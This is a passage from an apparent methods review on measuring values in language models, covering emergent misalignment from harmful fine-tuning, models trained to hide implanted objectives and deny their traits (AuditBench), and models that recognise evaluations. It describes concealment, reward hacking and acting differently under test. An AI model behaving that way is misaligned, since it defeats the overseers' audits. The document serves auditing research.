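In a null test, each model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. A biased labeller can't produce a difference on average, because it treats both sets alike. Kaplan took the idea from *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), an earlier study of methods for running models more efficiently. That study also tested a method that provably leaves a model's output unchanged, and the check exposed two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

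Kaplan ran the null test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in 1 of 40 for accepting oversight and in none for harmful requests. Two false alarms in 40 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% to 17%.

The null test covers only the randomness in a model's answers. When Kaplan tested the unmodified Qwen again on a different rented server, it scored 2.8 points lower on self-interest, and the interval excluded zero. The gap was only 0.3 points without the replies in which the model misunderstood the question or took no position, so it was probably a false alarm.

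Training results also vary with the random seed. Two Qwen models trained only on harmful answers with different seeds drifted by 12.1 and 12.4 points, and two Llama models drifted by 30.6 and 25.3. Kaplan didn't train a second control, although comparing two would have been the most useful null test for detecting an implanted value.

### The smallest detectable change

Suppose that a test reports a change whenever the measured drift $d$ is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% rule. If the true drift is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measurement falls short of that threshold half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. The minimum detectable drift is therefore

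$$D_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,SE = 2.8\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of stems and $s$ is the standard deviation of the drift from stem to stem. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving $D_{\min}$ takes four times as many stems. A developer who wants to catch a real change 95% of the time, instead of 80%, has to accept a minimum 1.29 times as large or write more questions.

The table gives the minimum detectable drift in percentage points for some comparisons where Kaplan found little or no drift.

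| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful and control | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful and control | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: control and unmodified | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: control and unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The reasoning model has the lowest figures because about 95% of its self-interest answers are aligned, which leaves little randomness. About 63% of Llama's are aligned, and yes-or-no answers vary more the closer the rate is to 50%. Detecting a drift of 5 points in Llama would take $30 \times (10.8/5)^2 \approx 140$ stems. With reasoning on, the harmful requests would fail to detect a true fall of 10 points about half the time.

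Paraphrases help less than new questions, because a model that answers one version badly tends to answer the others badly too. *GYROval* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the variance by

$$1 + \rho\,(m-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of related questions in a group and $\rho$ the correlation among them. Six paraphrases with a correlation of 0.4 give a factor of 3, so 180 replies carry as much information as 60 independent ones. Ignoring this can make a result look far more precise than it is. On one reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

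Kaplan allowed for the problem by resampling whole stems, and found factors of up to 3.0 in models that had drifted a lot. When the 75% model showed no drift with reasoning on, the factor was only 0.9. This is expected because two models that behave identically can't differ more on one stem than on another, so the null test can't show whether the intervals are wide enough when models do differ. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such intervals need about 50 groups, and that with 11 to 20 a nominal 5% test raises false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. With 30 stems, the true false-alarm rate may be somewhat above 5%.

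Asking both models the same questions makes a comparison more precise because it cancels much of the variation in question difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing answers can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can. Most of the remaining noise in Kaplan's comparisons came from the models' own randomness, and only 2% to 16% came from the labeller, so a better labeller would have barely helped. Using more stems would have made the comparisons more precise, as would asking each question more times, until differences between questions became the main source of noise.

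Rare behaviours need much more data. To distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with the same 80% chance of success, the number of independent replies needed from each model is

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0129}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}000.$$

Many studies of emergent misalignment use a set of only eight questions. Asking each one hundreds of times doesn't provide thousands of independent replies.

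When a test finds no change, researchers should also report how large a change it could have missed. With reasoning on, the 75% Qwen model's self-interest score was 1.2 points below the control's, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so Kaplan could rule out a drift of more than about 3 points in that setting. Llama's control scored 2.2 points below the unmodified model, with a wider interval from −8.6 to +4.2. Neither difference is statistically significant, but only the Qwen result is good evidence that little changed.

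### Dose curves with reasoning on and off

The table shows how the models changed as the harmful share of their training rose. The medical columns are the manipulation check, and give the share of harmful answers to 240 questions kept out of training. These shares are underestimates because the labeller recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. The last column gives a reading from Qwen's activations, as a percentage of the shift from the control to the 100% model.

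| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drift: Qwen, reasoning on | Self-interest drift: Qwen, reasoning off | Self-interest drift: Llama | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers: Qwen, reasoning off | Power-seeking reading: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
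| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

The model given a 75% dose was indistinguishable from the control with reasoning on, but 30 points less aligned with reasoning off. A developer who tested it only in its default setting, with reasoning on, would have concluded that it had resisted the harmful training. The smallest dose with a detectable effect on self-interest was 90% with reasoning on and 50% with it off. The 4.7-point fall at a dose of 25% was too small for the test to confirm, and confirming it would take nearly 90 stems.

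The procedure probably hid part of the drift, because Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again whenever the model used its whole token allowance on reasoning without answering. In a later experiment that cut long reasoning short and made the model answer, a drift of 4.4 points was still detectable at a dose of 75%.

Other studies also found that the detectable dose depends on the test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but training on computer code produced it only when 75% of the code was insecure. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active at a dose of 5%, when the behavioural score was still zero.

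In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture (a 90% dose), the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, the rate was 22% at a 20% dose and 25% at a 90% dose. The average rate rose steadily with the dose, but some questions did not follow this pattern. On a question that offers to grant the model a wish, adding more insecure code sometimes reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and the uncertainty intervals were too far apart for chance to explain the drop. A dose curve based on a handful of questions could therefore have the wrong shape.

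### Why reasoning hides the change

Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift in the 75% model. Kaplan let Qwen reason for a fixed number of tokens and then made it answer.

| Reasoning allowed (tokens) | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, 75% harmful | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Self-interest drift, 100% harmful | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |

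The model didn't seem to reach a selfish conclusion in its reasoning and then write an acceptable answer. In the 75% model, the labeller judged the reasoning aligned 95% of the time, the same rate as for the answers. It found misaligned reasoning before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases.

Kaplan then replaced the reasoning with filler. The first filler was a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, but most of the answers were then about the trip. The drift in the 75% model was about 15 points with 256 tokens of repeated dots or of one repeated sentence, compared with 23 with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. It is uncertain whether filler reduces drift, because its difference from no reasoning was significant in only one of four comparisons.

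Kaplan offers three explanations. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. This fits the partial effect of filler, since even a string of dots might shift the model towards how it behaves after reasoning. It also fits the medical results. The 100% model, which was trained on harmful advice, gave such advice in 54% of answers without reasoning and only 7% with it.

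Another explanation is that reasoning restores the influence of the model's original safety training. The main evidence is that real reasoning hid more drift than filler dots did. This isn't decisive, because the dots look little like Qwen's normal reasoning and may only partly trigger the behaviour that goes with it. To separate the two explanations, researchers could add reasoning to the harmful training examples and see whether the drift still disappears.

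The third explanation is that reasoning pushes every model towards the top of the scale, where differences are compressed. This effect can be estimated with log-odds, the scale that Højmark and colleagues used for programming styles. With reasoning off, the control gave aligned answers 87.8% of the time and the 75% model 57.4%, a gap of 1.68 in log-odds. With reasoning on, the control gave aligned answers 96.6% of the time. The same gap in log-odds would have put the 75% model at about 84%, or 12 points below the control, but the actual difference was about one point. Compression could therefore account for more than half of the shrinkage from 30 points. A 12-point gap would still have been easy to detect, so something else must have removed most of it.

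Researchers who test a value instrument on a reasoning model should report results with reasoning on and with reasoning off. In this experiment, the manipulation check and the self-interest test agreed within each setting. A researcher who checked the implant with reasoning off and ran the instrument with reasoning on would have wrongly concluded that the instrument had failed.

### Harmless training and the choice of comparison

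A model can also change after training on harmless data. Llama's control had a refusal rate on harmful requests 19 points lower than the unmodified Llama's, and with reasoning off, Qwen's control had a rate 31 points lower than the unmodified Qwen's. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, but they match earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. The refusal test correctly detected a change, but concluding that harmful data had caused it would be a false alarm.

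Using Kaplan's figures for Qwen, the table shows how the result depends on the comparison model.

| Model and test | Change from unmodified model | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| 100% harmful, reasoning on: refusals | −24.8 | −16.3 |
| 100% harmful, reasoning on: self-interest | −11.1 | −12.1 |
| 75% harmful, reasoning off: self-interest | −25.4 | −30.4 |
| 25% harmful, reasoning off: self-interest | +0.3 | −4.7 |

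On refusals, comparison with the unmodified model wrongly attributes about a third of the total fall to the harmful answers. On self-interest with reasoning off, the same comparison attributes too little to them. The control scored 5 points higher than the unmodified model, so the 25% model looks unchanged compared with the unmodified model but slightly worse compared with the control. That 5-point gain is uncertain, because it was no longer significant after the removal of replies that took no position.

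Which model to use as the baseline depends on the question. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model should compare it with the original, since weaker refusals matter whatever caused them. Researchers testing whether an instrument detects an implanted value need to compare the model with the control.

Readings from inside a model need a control even more. Kaplan measured power-seeking with a method from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). The method gives the original model five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions. The average difference in activations between the two groups defines a direction, and the reading is how far a trained model has moved along it. The control, a Qwen model trained on correct advice, behaved no worse on self-interest,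 but that training moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content moved it beyond the control. Someone who compared the control with the unmodified model could have reported a large rise in power-seeking after harmless training.

Nghiem and colleagues nevertheless report a false positive rate of only 2.0%, and their monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous models. It combines readings for seven traits, which helps to separate harmful training from other training that changes a model just as much. However, the 468 test cases were successive versions saved during just 36 training runs, so they are less varied than their number suggests. Twelve of those runs used number sequences that barely changed the models. Including these easy cases probably makes the false positive rate look lower than it would be for a mixture of ordinary fine-tuned models.

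Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of matched controls in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets and on harmless counterparts, then measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and dangerous advice. On a scale where 0 means no change from the unmodified model and 1 means the worst possible result, the 104 controls trained on harmless data averaged −0.023, and the models trained on harmful data averaged 0.233. One control reached 0.275, and no other exceeded 0.090. A cut-off of 0.1 would have flagged 1 control in 104, but choosing a cut-off after seeing the scores makes a test look better than it is.

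The exception among the controls was a Ministral model trained on secure code. Secure code was also the only harmless dataset that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, so it may have changed the model for reasons unrelated to security. Even identical prompts may not make two datasets comparable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after training on just a few good examples. Most of the effect came from a difference in response length, and after the researchers equalised the lengths, the models no longer recovered so easily.

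Two of the harmful datasets trained behaviours that Domingues and colleagues also measured, so they could roughly check whether the training had worked. Qwen3.8-27B failed this check because training on made-up facts and on flattery left those behaviours unchanged. Its average score of 0.001 therefore doesn't count as a failure of the test. The researchers suspect that their training method couldn't reach much of this model's unusual architecture.

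Testing many values at once creates more false alarms. If seven independent scales each have a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^7$, or about 30%. Kaplan began with seven dimensions, chose self-interest and oversight because they showed the largest changes, and then wrote new questions for both to avoid counting a chance result twice. On the new questions, the self-interest drift fell from about 18 points to 12. Averaging the dimensions would have avoided this problem but missed the effect, since the overall score in the first run fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise.

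### Ceilings and headroom

A ceiling effect occurs when scores start so close to the end of a scale that they can't move much further. With reasoning on, Qwen's control gave aligned answers on self-interest 96.6% of the time. Training that made it less selfish could raise the score by at most 3.4 points, barely more than the smallest detectable change. Kaplan also had a language model grade the replies from 1 to 7 to try to catch partial changes, but 97% of the control's replies already scored 7.

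Domingues and colleagues adjust for the room that remains. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, their headroom-adjusted shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

When $r'$ is higher than $r$, the adjusted shift is the rise as a share of the replies that were good before training. The adjustment matters most for deception, which was already common before training. Gemma 4 31B's deception rate started at 70% and rose by an average of 12 points, while Llama 3.3 70B's started at 46% and rose by 24. The plain rise is twice as large for Llama, but the adjusted shifts are almost equal (0.43 for Gemma and 0.45 for Llama).

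The formula exaggerates improvements in a model that starts badly. A fall from 60% to 54% counts as −0.15, and a rise from 5% to 11% counts as +0.06. This probably inflates the controls' average shift in deception, which was −0.114.

It also helps little with Kaplan's reasoning model, which starts near the good end of the scale and could score much worse. The next table applies three measures to the same self-interest results.

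| Qwen model | Misaligned replies, control → trained | Rise in points | Headroom-adjusted shift | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% harmful, reasoning on | 3.4% → 4.6% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 75% harmful, reasoning off | 12.2% → 42.6% | 30 | 0.35 | 1.68 |
| 100% harmful, reasoning on | 3.4% → 15.5% | 12 | 0.13 | 1.65 |
| 100% harmful, reasoning off | 12.2% → 55.2% | 43 | 0.49 | 2.18 |

At a dose of 75%, all three measures show that reasoning hides most of the change. The measures give different results at 100%, where reasoning removes about 70% of the rise in points but only about a quarter of the log-odds gap. The right figure depends on the question. A company that wants to know how many bad replies its users will see needs the figure in points, while log-odds are more useful to a researcher asking whether reasoning weakened the underlying tendency.

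None of these adjustments makes a small change easier to detect, because they rescale the noise along with the change. Questions whose answers start nearer the middle of the scale leave room for movement in both directions, but those answers vary more, so the test needs more answers.

### What the doses leave unknown

Kaplan knew how many harmful medical answers each model had trained on, but nobody specified how self-interested a model should become after reading 1,500 or 4,500 of them. The self-interest was a side effect of the training, so the curves relate a score to an amount of training material, not to a known amount of the value. When the 25% model's score fell by 4.7 points, the test may have detected a small real change, or the model may not have changed at all. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how sensitive the test is at each dose, which would require several models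 known to have the value.

The results also come from short chats with two small models, trained on two topics. The second topic, risky financial advice, was tested only at doses of 0% and 100%. Most doses had a single training run, including 90%, 95% and 99%, where the drift first appeared with reasoning on. The effects of training might be easier or harder to detect in a larger reasoning model.

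A stricter test would vary the dose of a value for which researchers can calculate the correct choices, such as the crew-assignment rule that Baines and colleagues implanted. Researchers could train several copies at each dose, along with several matched controls, and record how often the instrument flags models in each group.

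## Models trained not to admit their values

In the questionnaire studies described so far, nobody had trained the models to deny their traits. Such training creates the hardest case for a stated measure, which relies only on what a model says about itself. Suppose one copy of a model flatters its users and another doesn't, but both give identical answers to every question about flattery, denying that they do it. No scoring method can use those answers to tell the two copies apart. A revealed measure might still do so, because a model that has the value must flatter users at least sometimes.

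A model may also deny a value because it can't describe that value. Atkinson and colleagues' Qwen3 model made the right choices long before it could describe its preferences. Longer training or better questions might help with that, but they won't help much if the model has learned to give the wrong answer.

### Faking in human tests

Psychologists have studied a similar problem, which they call faking, for more than a century. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* (Röhner, Thoss and Uziel, 2023) describes faking as presenting oneself in whatever way helps achieve a personal goal, such as getting a job. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, faking raises average scores, narrows the spread between people and makes the scores less reliable. A model trained to deny a value may have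 no goal and may only have learned to avoid certain sentences, but its score will be misleading in much the same way.

Many questionnaires include a validity scale, also called a lie scale, to catch fakers. Its items describe virtues that hardly anyone has. Röhner and colleagues give the examples "I never swear" and "When I hear people talking privately, I avoid listening." People who claim many of these virtues are probably exaggerating, though a few may be telling the truth.

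People do score higher on these scales when they try to look good. *Identifying positive impression management using the MMPI-2 and the MMPI-2-RF* (Picard, Aparcero and colleagues, 2023) combined 27 studies of the clinical questionnaire that Vasiliuk and colleagues later gave to language models. On its L scale, people who presented themselves too favourably scored 1.30 standard deviations higher than people who answered genuinely. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages catches 74% of the fakers and wrongly flags 26% of the genuine respondents. A stricter cut-off that flags only 5% of genuine respondents catches about 37% of the fakers.

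A high score on a social desirability scale doesn't show that a particular person is lying, however. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, compared scores on such scales with behaviour in economic games, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger. High scorers should be less generous than other people if the scales mainly detect exaggeration, and more generous if they mainly detect real virtue. Across 41 samples and 8,980 people, the correlation between scores and behaviour in the games was 0.04. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales don't clearly measure either trait and advise against using them.

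Coaching people to avoid detection weakens some scales for detecting faking more than others. Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2* summarises research on people who exaggerate symptoms, whereas these models hide their values. Coaching reduced one scale's effect by 40% and another's by about 10%, though both still separated fakers from genuine respondents by more than a standard deviation. Training a model not to confess is rather like coaching, so researchers shouldn't judge an instrument only with questions that resemble the training questions.

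Lie scales would need rewriting for language models, because a statement like "I never swear" may be literally true of an assistant. The built-in checks that exposed Falcon-7B Instruct work better, because they detect contradictory answers and agreement with every statement. But a model that falsely denies one value and answers everything else normally would pass them.

### Choices between equally attractive answers

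Another approach is to make faking harder. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, wrote 50 imaginary characters with known scores on five personality traits and had nine models answer as each character, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The models rated 60 statements separately in one format and compared the same statements in 30 pairs in the other, with each pair matched so that both statements sounded about equally good. A pair might set being organised against being friendly.

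For each trait, the researchers calculated how far a character's score moved between the two instructions, $\Delta$, and divided the average movement by its standard deviation:

$$d_z = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{SD(\Delta)}.$$

All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly towards the more desirable answer with separate ratings, but only 4 did with matched pairs. The pairs recovered the characters' true scores somewhat less well, though the correlation was still at least 0.50 for most models. The comparison puts the pairs at a slight disadvantage, because they produced half as many answers.

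This is good evidence that matched pairs reduce a general tendency to give answers that look good, but weaker evidence about concealment. The main recovery figures come from the honest condition, so they don't show how well the pairs recover a trait while the model is faking. A model trained to hide its concern for animals could also pick the other statement whenever animals come up, however well the pair is matched.

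Indirect questions may help too. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes models that avoid admitting to less respectable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but reveal them when answering contextual prompts. Nobody had implanted hedonism in those models, though, so the indirect answers could be the misleading ones.

### AuditBench

An earlier paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people can find something that a model conceals. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way training scores its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the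 success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one, all built on Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 14 behaviours, several of which also appeared in the tests of Bloom, such as concern for animal welfare, deference to users and growing excitability. The 14 also included a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on synthetic documents about it. They then trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

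The researchers say the finished models don't confess when asked directly, but in their measurements confessions became rare without disappearing. The results from before the concealment training are just as relevant to questionnaires. At that stage, all the models trained on documents often admitted their behaviour, but most of the models trained on conversations didn't do so reliably. A measure that relies on what models say about themselves would therefore have missed many of the conversation-trained models even without the concealment training.

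The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the implanted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text that the model continues outside the chat format | 58.0% |
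| Batches of messages that the model writes in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies whose opening words are supplied | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter a model's activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training. They slightly lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training.

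The training method mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall, which has the model continue raw text, succeeded about 85% of the time on document-trained models, probably because it prompts them to reproduce the kind of text they were trained on. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies about 31% on conversation-trained models, since there are equal numbers of each.

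These rates are less precise than you would expect from 896 runs per tool, because the runs cover only 14 behaviours and the researchers had tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 models. Some behaviours were also much harder to identify than others. With chat alone, the agent identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17 of 64.

In their manipulation check, Sheshadri and colleagues found that every Llama model showed its implanted behaviour more than the unmodified version did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter check to thirteen AuditBench organisms, with Qwen3-14B as the control. Each had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to suitable prompts and exceed the control by at least 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. The larger Llama models, which produced the main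 AuditBench results, might do better, but this result is a reason to repeat the check before using any of these organisms to test an instrument.

### Finding an unknown value and scoring a named one

AuditBench tests open-ended auditing, where the investigator doesn't know what to look for. A value instrument estimates how strongly a model holds a value chosen in advance, and this task can fail for different reasons than open-ended auditing.

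An audit often fails because the investigator never thinks of the right explanation. For the models that grow more excitable, the summaries of test conversations described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. An instrument with a scale for enthusiasm would have avoided this mistake. When the agent could only chat with the models, it identified one model's scepticism about AI regulation in just 1 of 16 runs, because that model expresses it only when discussing specific legislation. A researcher measuring attitudes to regulation would probably include questions about specific laws.

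An audit can also find a behaviour that an instrument would miss. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write messages in the user's place, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. That clue led the agent to the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment training. A test of honest feedback would miss it unless one of the test's users claimed to work at Anthropic. However, the clue doesn't show how strongly the model favours these researchers, which is what an instrument is supposed to measure.

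AuditBench's scoring is lenient by the standards of a test of values. An investigator who knew the list of 14 behaviours and named the same ten every time would succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The agent didn't have the list, but it could reasonably guess flattery for any assistant. The experiment also reports no false positive rate, because every model had an implanted behaviour. Some evidence suggests that false alarms could be a problem, since models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then wasted time investigating those faults.

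To test a value instrument against denial, researchers would need four groups of models.

| | Not trained to deny the value | Trained to deny the value |
|---|---|---|
| Has the value | Ordinary sensitivity | Sensitivity despite denial |
| Doesn't have the value | Ordinary false positives | False positives caused by the denial training |

AuditBench provides ready-made models only for the top right cell. The bottom right cell is also needed, because without it an instrument that only detects evasive answers would appear to detect the hidden value.

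### Models that recognise a test

A test can also miss a value that a model never denies, if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reported an early sign of this. The researchers varied how many personality questions they asked and found that many models skewed their answers towards socially desirable ones. Okada and colleagues interpret the result as models detecting that they are being evaluated.

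Developers often look for such recognition in a model's written reasoning, but the reasoning can leave it out, just as it masked a trained change in Kaplan's experiment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only the mentions would have suggested that recognition had become rarer. But the question may have prompted some of the recognition, so neither figure shows what the models recognized during the test.

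Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B that adds a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but rarely mentions the evaluation in words. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

| Material | No statement about testing | Told it is an evaluation | Told it isn't an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
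| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The sign clearly depends on whether the model has been told about an evaluation. When it hasn't been told, the sign mostly tracks how exam-like the question is. It appeared more often on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that the question looked like a test item (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts where Qwen had suspected that someone was testing its behaviour (−0.09). The sign is therefore a poor indicator of that suspicion, which matters more for a moral dilemma than recognising a test item. The sign almost never appeared in tasks with software tools, but it stayed rare there even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so its rarity is not evidence that models take agent tasks for real work.

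The researchers then checked whether three kinds of tool could predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They scored each tool by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen answer with the sign above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The best version of each kind, at the best position in the text, had a median score of 0.66, 0.72 or 0.63 across four sets of prompts. These figures overstate how well the tools work, because the researchers picked the best versions after comparing many. On one of the four sets, none of the three could be distinguished from guessing. On another, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.97, so a tool could do well there without detecting recognition.

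Researchers can't yet rely on such tools to discard the answers in which a model recognised the test. They may not always need to, because recognition matters only if it changes the answers, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's awareness of testing changed its behaviour, though the direction differed between models. They also cite an experiment in which adding or removing statements of awareness had little effect.

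Researchers can measure the effect on a value instrument by giving it to the same organisms and controls with different statements about testing. When Donnelly and colleagues told their organism that it was in deployment, the sign still appeared on 98.3% of the exam questions. When they told it that this was not an evaluation, the sign appeared on 0.1%. A model can be tested while in real use, so a prompt that only mentions deployment may not solve the problem.

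## Disagreement between stated and revealed values in ordinary models

Models that nobody has trained to deny anything also state values that differ from the ones their choices reveal. A model organism's training record helps researchers decide which measure is wrong, but for an ordinary model they have only the two scores, and most studies measure how far these disagree.

### How large the disagreement is

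The mismatch that Chiu and colleagues found for privacy extends to the other values they tested. Across all sixteen, the rank correlation between stated and revealed order was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With so few values, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is roughly −0.70 to 0.21. The results are compatible with no relationship but not with close agreement. Confusion over the names of the values probably didn't cause the mismatch, because adding definitions to the questions barely changed the stated rankings.

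Many such comparisons use questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch might only mean that human traits describe language models badly. To avoid this, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things that assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and Contreras grouped items whose scores rose and fell together into five scales. The models also replied to 20 ordinary user prompts. For the same five traits, 151 people rated a sample of the replies and three language models rated all of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models, and the last column shows how reliably people's ratings distinguished one model from another.

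| Scale | Self-report with human ratings | Judges with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference (withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses) | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

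The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings lowers all these correlations. If the reliability of the ratings is $r_{yy}$ and the self-reports are almost free of noise, the highest expected correlation is about $\sqrt{r_{yy}}$. For verbosity, the ratings had a reliability of 0.31, which gives a maximum of $\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56$. The observed correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of that, but it is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

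The result for guardedness is more informative, because noise can't explain it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Of the five traits, people rated guardedness most reliably, and the judges largely agreed with their ratings. Most of these traits are habits rather than values, though guardedness is close to a value.

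Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise people on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour in all three areas. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled women's letters with praise for their warmth, language that can count against women in hiring. Within a model family, larger models tended to look less racist on the questionnaire but give more unequal housing advice.

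Scores on the same questionnaires did correlate with one another as human research predicts. Sexism scores correlated 0.47 with racism scores, and endorsement of fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. Jung and colleagues count this as convergent validity, but a general tendency toward socially acceptable answers would also produce both correlations. Some scores were also unstable. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

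The gap looks smaller in Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, than their summary of it suggests. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health in Nigeria, and asked seven models whether they agreed with each of 56 values in each setting. The models then chose between two first-person descriptions of an action, one in keeping with the value and one against it. The main measure was an F1 score for rejecting values,

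$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{2b+m},$$

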